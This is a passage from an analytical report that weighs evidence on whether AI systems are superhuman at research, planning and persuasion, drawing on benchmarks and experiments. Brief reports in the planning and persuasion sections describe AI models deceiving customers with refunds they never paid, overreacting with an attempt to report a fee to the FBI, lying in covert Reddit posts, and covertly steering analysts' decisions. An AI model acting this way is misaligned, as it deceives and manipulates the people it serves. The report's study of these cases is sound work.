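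Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), though a specialist might be interested in even fewer of 30 random papers by human number theorists. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a more favourable judgment from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human with the model's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics for people under 40. A better test would mix AI and human papers and ask experts to rank them without knowing which were which.

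### The AI companies' own measurements

AI companies can observe how much of their own research AI now does, which outsiders can't. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. It also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result could depend on how those models interpreted "leads".

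An AI system can do a large share of research work without speeding up research much. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, projects would finish 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly, or make people faster at the rest. The 1.35 estimate is consistent with Anthropic's finding that there had been no sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

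OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such a system is valuable, but OpenAI is far from claiming that it outperforms the best researchers. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

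Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages risks from its models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic had not identified any current model as past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately.

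A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so the word "may" commits Anthropic to very little. It also had a commercial reason to make its progress sound fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the original prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan. Still, a company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so the statement is more credible than a remark in an interview.

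Crossing the threshold would mean that AI had greatly accelerated research at one company. This could happen even if no system beat the best researchers, if thousands of fast and fairly competent agents took over their routine work. The same document says that Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely have Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

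## Are AI systems superhuman at planning?

"Planning" can mean at least four abilities: finding a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, outwitting an opponent who is also planning, judging how likely events are, and keeping a long project going when things go wrong. People often cite success in one as evidence of another. Computers have long been better than people at finding sequences of steps, and specially trained programs beat the best human players of several strategy games. AI systems forecast short-term events about as well as the best humans. But nobody has shown that an AI system can run a long project in the real world better than a capable person.

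### Finding the steps

In research on automated planning, a problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In a delivery problem, a truck can drive only between connected cities. A plan is any list of permitted actions that leads from the start to the goal, so a simple program can check it step by step. Programs called classical planners find plans by searching through possible sequences of actions.

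Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University used such problems to argue that language models can't plan. They think the models retrieve something resembling a plan from their training data without working out what each action would do. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, and most found a valid plan. The language models did poorly on the same set of problems. Even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests in the group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022).

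One telling test disguises planning problems by changing the names of the actions and objects. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it should defeat a system that relies on remembered examples. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a model from OpenAI's o1 family, the first reasoning models, solved 41.6 per cent of 600 disguised problems after seeing one example, taking an average of 82 seconds per problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

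Newer models have overturned the general conclusion. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan automatically. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per task.

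| System | Type | Tasks solved | Tasks solved when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

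Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped it there. But it never recognised the other four, and disguising those only reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134. Such a small drop is hard to explain by memory alone.

Gemini's lead over the classical planners is less secure. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in four. Without the domain about making and serving sandwiches, Scorpion Maidu would have led 211 to 201. Running all three planners side by side would have solved at least 253 tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation Gemini used. Classical planners also remain far better at finding the shortest plan. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine slightly older models with Fast Downward and found the models' performance strong but inconsistent.

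Corrêa and colleagues did not test humans, and few people would be willing to write out 1,000 correct moves by hand. Computers were superhuman at large problems of this kind well before language models existed, and a developer can give any model the same ability by adding a classical planner to its harness. But the planner needs a complete description of the problem. A manager who wants to open a factory has no list of every permitted action and its effects, and much of her work is finding these out.

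### Outplaying an opponent

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so they can break their promises. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model for the negotiations with a separate program for choosing moves. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Cicero was therefore a strong player, but it was not shown to be better than the best human players.

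Programs have since gone further in games without conversation. In Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces, and the game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). DeepMind's DeepNash, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts and ranked third on the online platform Gravon. In November 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues described their program Ataraxos as vastly superhuman. It clearly beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

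The statistical evidence is better than most for Generals.io, a fast online war game in which players can't see most of the enemy's territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics chips. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The shorter match is weaker evidence, since an agent only as good as its opponent would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time. In the longer match, the human had 256 games to look for a weakness like KataGo's, but won only about a quarter of them.

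These programs learned by playing an enormous number of games against themselves. The simulator for Generals.io can produce more than 40 million frames of play per second on one chip, and the agent's only reward was for winning. A company considering a merger has no such simulator. Like Deep Blue, the Generals.io agent can play only one game.

We have much less evidence about general-purpose models that weren't trained for a particular game. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won Kaggle's chess tournament for general-purpose models, but Magnus Carlsen guessed that its rating was about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models now learn new rules very well, but Astra didn't play them against a skilled human opponent. Nobody seems to have published a Diplomacy or Stratego match between a current general-purpose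 model and the best human players.

### Forecasting what will happen

Choosing between two plans requires an estimate of how each would turn out. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasting on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model in 2025 a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

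In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, slightly ahead of that date. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. This result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either side.

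The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

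Another objection is that AI systems can copy the market price. On market questions, they are given the current price, which is already a probability estimate. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the price, once he allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came closest. If copying the price works about as well as the best human judgement, a system that ties with the best humans on these questions has given only weak evidence that it can judge events that have no market, such as the results of most choices in a business plan.

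Metaculus provides a fresher comparison, because professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions there in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The two sides are now nearly level, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

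#### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Two weeks before the end, a bot called laertes led the best human by 660.6 points to 620.6, or about 6 per cent, in the standings that de Neufville reproduced.

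Few of the Cup's hundreds of entrants try to answer every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3 per cent, but was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half. The summer winner beat everyone, so the partial entries don't diminish its rank, but its serious opponents probably numbered closer to fifty than to several hundred, and they weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. When the next Cup ends on 1 January 2027, Metaculus will have a second result to compare with this one.

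One large profit on a prediction market proves little about an AI's forecasting skill, though some people find such profits more convincing than any tournament. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) believed a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi, a prediction market, in seven months. That means doubling the money nearly 16 times. If a million people each staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses in a row, about 15 of them would win every toss. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so a few could make that much by luck. A record of many small winning bets would be much harder to attribute to luck.

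#### Questions that begin with "if"

Planners mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The post reports that experts at the institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though they had no good measurement yet.

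Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose shops usually cut their prices when sales are low. Then sales are likely to be low in the months after a price cut, and a forecaster who predicts low sales "if the shop cuts its prices" is right. But the cut may have raised sales above what they would otherwise have been. The owner needs to know the effect of the cut, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

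The institute's researchers are trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one decision, play on from there many times, and measure the effect. This gives them a correct answer to compare with the AI's forecast, at least within the game.

Long-range forecasts are another gap. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and a forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. AI is clearly cheaper. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while a forecast from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A planner could therefore afford to compare hundreds of options, which may be worth more than a small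 gain in accuracy.

### Carrying a plan through

Even a system that is very reliable at each step can fail at a long plan. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step plan only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
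| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Recovering from mistakes affects the result as much as avoiding them does. If the same system notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, 0.1 per cent of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes the 100-step plan 90 per cent of the time. People make plenty of mistakes in any project that lasts for months, and they manage largely because they notice them. A test would not measure this skill if it ended at the first error or before errors could build up.

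Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, designed Vending-Bench in 2025 to measure performance over a longer period. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for several simulated months. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent keeps doing them sensibly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the human baseline. But that baseline was one person who played once, for about five hours, and an experienced shopkeeper might have done far better. Some runs also went very badly despite the model's higher average. In one, the model misunderstood a delivery date, a mistake that a human manager would probably have caught by checking the storeroom. The model then decided that the business had failed and tried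 to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

The second version of the test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000, a record at the time but only about an eighth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a good strategy could make. A human player might also fall well short of that figure. Several generations of models have appeared since and may have closed much of the gap. Opus 4.6 also increased its profits by promising refunds that it didn't pay, which cost it nothing in the simulation but could ruin a real shop.

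In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. By the end of the year, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar AI-run shop in its newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving away its stock, including a games console, and the shop was left more than $1,000 in debt.

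No human manager ran an identical shop in these trials, so they can't show how far the AI was from human level. They do suggest that simulations overstate how well an AI would run a real business, where customers have good reason to look for weaknesses. AI agents do better over long periods when a computer can check their progress. OpenAI's agents worked on their fluid-flow proof for 88 hours, for instance, but a shop manager has no program that can check on day 10 whether the plan is still sound.

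### Why real strategy is so hard to test

If an AI strategist would win 60 per cent of evenly matched contests against the best human strategists, testers would need about 190 contests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual significance level. Straka and colleagues could collect more than that against a single opponent, but a chief executive may decide on only a handful of mergers in a career, and a general may never fight two comparable wars.

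The results also arrive slowly. It might take five years to learn whether a company was right to enter a new market, and by then the AI system that recommended the move would be obsolete. Even those results are hard to interpret, because luck, such as a recession or a rival's scandal, can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed.

Testers could avoid the wait by asking experts to grade the plans. But experts often disagree about the best move in business, war or politics, and these fields have no equivalent of a chess engine to show who is right. Because the experts would be grading a document, the test could also end up measuring persuasion instead of planning. An AI that writes unusually convincing plans could get the highest marks even if its plans worked no better than anyone else's.

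Testers can repeat simulations and war games many times, and Freeciv shows how they can measure the effect of a single decision. But designers have to decide in advance what is possible. Real strategists often win by doing something the other side hadn't considered, such as forming an unlikely alliance or changing the law, and a simulation can't reward a move it doesn't include.

The four-area claim concerns distant goals, so the most important abilities are carrying a plan through, forecasting the effects of one's own actions and coping with opponents who adapt. A system can use a tool for formal planning. The best evidence of superhuman planning comes from formal problems and games, where the rules are fixed and success is easy to score, but this is weak evidence about the work that the claim describes. No test yet compares AI systems with good human managers or strategists on that work.

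## Are AI systems superhuman at persuasion?

In text conversations of about 15 minutes with strangers who have agreed to take part, the best AI systems change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. This is probably the best comparison between general-purpose models and human experts in any of the four areas, because the researchers recruited real experts, paid them for success and gave them time to prepare. But much persuasion involves listeners who are busy or hostile, already know the speaker, or stand to lose something, and hardly anyone has compared AI with skilled people in those situations.

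### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually measure persuasion as a change in stated opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. Some ratings would change anyway, so a control group has a conversation about something unrelated. Suppose agreement rises by 15 points on average after a conversation with an AI, by 10 after one with a human persuader, and by 2 in the control group. The AI's effect is then 13 points, the human's is 8, and the AI's lead is 5. Without human persuaders, a study can still show that AI changes minds, but it can't show that AI is better at this than people.

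A change in behaviour is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in a rating, because someone can move ten points towards a policy on a questionnaire and still vote as before. The evidence is stronger still if the change lasts for months.

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, also separates persuasion from manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to avoid that process. The four-area claim covers both, but most experiments test honest argument, partly because deceiving participants raises ethical problems.

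### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. In three of the experiments, participants used an online text chat to discuss one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade with facts and information.

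The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen laypeople to champions. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten questions by vote and spent about eight hours on paid research. The professional canvassers had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The most persuasive members of the selected and professional groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

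| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

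The AI's effect was about 13 points, roughly one and a half times that of the elite debaters. Its practical importance depends on how many people the AI reaches. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved 13 points in the same direction, 13 per cent of people would cross the midpoint, compared with about 8 per cent for the debaters. A difference of that size could decide a close referendum if everyone had the conversation and the change lasted until the vote.

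Averages could hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. Each estimate came from a small number of conversations, and the statistical method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average. Even without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if all these people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

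A more serious doubt is whether the task measures expert persuasion. World-class debaters did only about one point better than the amateur tournament winners, and professional canvassers did no better than those winners. Either expertise adds little to persuasion, or a text chat with a stranger leaves out much of what experts do well. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, and debaters speak to judges who have also heard the other side. If the chat leaves out those skills, AI beat the experts only at a task similar to their usual work.

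### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. Compared only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

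Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to an average of about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

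### Better arguments or more of them?

The limits on speed and length cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

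A rough calculation suggests that the debaters may even have made better use of each fact. After coaching, their claims rose by 54 per cent, or 1.6, to about 4.6 per conversation, yet they tied with the slowed AI, which made 12. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 had reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If every cut of the same proportion reduces the effect by the same number of points, the debaters should have been about 3.6 points behind the slowed AI. The tie suggests that they chose their facts better, or persuaded partly by other means.

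The experiment can't isolate the effect of facts, because the limits changed the speed, length and content of the AI's replies at once. A long, fluent answer may make the writer seem knowledgeable even if it contains few facts. To separate the effect of facts from that of length, researchers would have to compare long replies that contain many facts with long replies that contain few.

If an AI leads because it presents more evidence, whether that lead should count as superhuman depends on the stated conditions. If both sides may work at their natural speed, a persuader that can present more evidence in 14 minutes is better at the task, however it does so. But the rules favoured the AI somewhat, because nobody could paste in prepared text and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply.

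The AI's advantage might also shrink in speech. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, and an AI could not talk much faster without losing the listener. But typing speed does limit the human staff of a campaign that communicates by text. The result therefore supports a claim about written conversation much better than one about persuasion in general.

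A model that makes many factual claims can get many of them wrong. Hackenburg also led an earlier study of 19 models and nearly 80,000 people, published in Science in 2025. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* reports that models told to focus on facts and information made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. With such instructions, the accuracy of one GPT-4 model fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A false claim can work well on a listener who cannot check it, but is risky when an informed opponent is there to rebut it.

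### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence (95 per cent interval 0.0 to 12.8) and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1). The AI's effect was nearly three times as large, a difference of 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). In a revised version of the paper, the difference is 14.7 pence and the ratio is more than three.

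The lead in pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' own effect might have been close to zero, which would make the ratio very large. The sums were also tiny, and the researchers provided the money. When the company raised money for the charity in earlier years, donors gave £36.50 each on average. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict real donations.

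Still, this experiment makes it harder to attribute AI's success only to the facts it presents. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on techniques it had not been told to use, such as helping people plan when and how to give. These ratings might simply reflect a good overall impression of the AI.

### Why other comparisons were closer

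Earlier studies gave less clear results. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the results varied widely, depending mostly on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Results also depend on which humans the AI is compared with, as the table of laypeople and experts shows.

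A single message gives AI little chance to use its speed. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 4,955 Americans read short political messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. Without an assigned role, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. But it had a clear advantage only on positions associated with the political right, such as the claim that elections are rigged. On positions associated with the left, the two were about equal. If GPT-4 were a better writer in general, it should have had an advantage on both sides, so the difference may be due as much to these particular consultants as to GPT-4.

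People who are paid to succeed at persuasion are a tougher comparison group, though not an expert one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards assigned answers. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time and paid human persuaders 59.9 per cent, a difference of 7.6 points (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 10.6). The gap was wider when the assigned answer was wrong (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than when it was right (88.6 against 85.1), perhaps partly because many quiz takers already knew the right answers, which left less room for persuasion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model did better because it expressed more conviction.

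In a formal debate, the AI faces an opponent who can rebut its arguments. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2 per cent, which is close enough to half that it could easily be chance, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It came across as clearer and more confident than the humans but was no more convincing and used no better evidence.

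The model is old, so its ranking doesn't describe systems from late 2026. The debate format may partly explain why the later experiments had different results. Each debater had the same six-turn structure, and an opponent could expose weak points that a layperson in a private chat would miss. Nobody seems to have repeated the contest with one of the best current models.

The choice of judges can also change the result. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025) reports that expert debate coaches preferred cases built by an AI system, DeepDebater, to those written by humans. Coaches are skilled at judging debate, but a case that impresses them may not persuade an ordinary voter.

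Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. Kobi Hackenburg was an author of the consultant study, the debate study and both large studies of conversation. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and the 2026 data and code are public. But nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison with experts, and a similar result from an unrelated team would add more than another experiment by the same researchers.

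### People who would rather not listen

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects outside the laboratory. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot. Even if each voter who replied moved by 13 points, the average movement across all the voters texted would be about 0.2 points.

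Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many other things can make polls wrong, and an advertisement with AI-generated pictures is not a conversation with an AI. The low reply rate also doesn't show how AI compares with humans, since volunteers who texted the same voters might have had just as few replies. But getting someone's attention is part of persuasion, and the AIs in the experiments didn't have to do it.

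Linch estimates that AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include winning attention, building relationships and influencing whole populations. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. That is reasonable for the broad ability, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

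One covert experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers in Zurich posted arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts did better than 98 per cent of the forum's users, whereas contractors at OpenAI had placed the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one claimed to be a victim of rape. The result therefore reflects invented credentials as well as skill at argument, and the audience had again asked to hear arguments.

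AI can be effective at persuading people who disagree with a position. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the position and 3.7 among those who agreed more. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments before recent elections, also notes larger effects on people who opposed the candidate. This is partly because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only ten points. People who oppose a policy but are willing to chat about it are also far easier to reach than those who leave the chat.

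Millions of people already consult AI, which gives it a way to reach them that canvassers lack. In an Anthropic experiment, 50 professional analysts worked on a problem with AI assistants that had secret instructions to favour one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose the AI's option in 86 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected without such influence, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* reports that analysts who already had a view changed it 60 per cent of the time when the assistant disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed.

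The assistants had much less influence on the final recommendation about whether to expand a programme. Among analysts whose assistant favoured expansion, 54 per cent recommended it, compared with 36 per cent of the others. With about 25 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't test a human colleague in the assistant's role, so it shows that a trusted AI can influence experts but not that it does so better than a trusted person.

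Challenging an AI's answers may not protect people much against being persuaded by it. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG in which a model argued harder when people tried to check its answers, even when it was wrong, though a stubborn human adviser might do the same.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again, typically five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of the original. The humans' effect had also faded substantially. The AI's remaining lead over the human persuaders can't have been more than about 1.9 points, unless the humans had pushed people in the wrong direction. The conversation also no longer had any detectable effect on how much participants gave from a new £1 bonus.

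Other studies that measured persuasion sooner afterwards found that more of the effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third remained after a month. The studies differ too much to combine, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears within months and a small part may last. A campaign could time its conversations for the week before a vote, but changing someone's lasting commitments would require repeated conversations.

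There is little evidence about whether AI would be good at persuading people over a long period. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude less as the questions went on, while the human persuaders kept their influence. Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had good reason to stop trusting it. A persuader who gave honest advice for months and lied once might do much better, but no experiment has compared AI with humans over that long.

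The quiz also provides a little evidence about persuasion against people's own interests. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and Claude misled them into wrong ones more often than human persuaders did. But they thought they were choosing the right answer, and the stakes were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at this kind of persuasion is still largely untested in cases where a person would lose savings, a job or a friendship.

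## What does being superhuman in all four areas at once add?

The claim that AI is superhuman at computer security, research, planning and persuasion could describe three different situations. Four separate systems might each beat the experts in one area. A single system might beat the experts in all four areas when testers test each area separately. Or a single system might combine the four abilities in one undertaking. To take control of a company, for example, it might break into the network, invent new tools, talk an employee out of raising the alarm, and change its plan when something goes wrong.

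The most striking results in the four areas come from different programs, though writers often use such evidence to suggest that one system could do everything. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote the 722 manuscripts, and the agent that topped the Generals.io rankings can play only that game. Genewein and colleagues list similar feats side by side, including faster methods of multiplying matrices, proposals for new uses of existing drugs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The list serves their purpose well, which is to show what might soon cost only a few dollars, but it doesn't describe the abilities of any one system because no single system did all of it.

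Enough of the studies tested Claude Opus 4.6 to give a rough profile of one model. It beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity and could often finish software tasks that take skilled people many hours. But it got through only half of AISI's simulated attack on a company, and it made far less money in the vending machine test than a good strategy could have. Anyone who had seen only the charity result would have greatly overestimated the model's skill at running a business. Newer models are probably better at all of these tasks.

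### How likely are all four together?

If a new system has an even chance of being superhuman in each area, its chance of being superhuman in all four depends on how strongly the underlying abilities are correlated.

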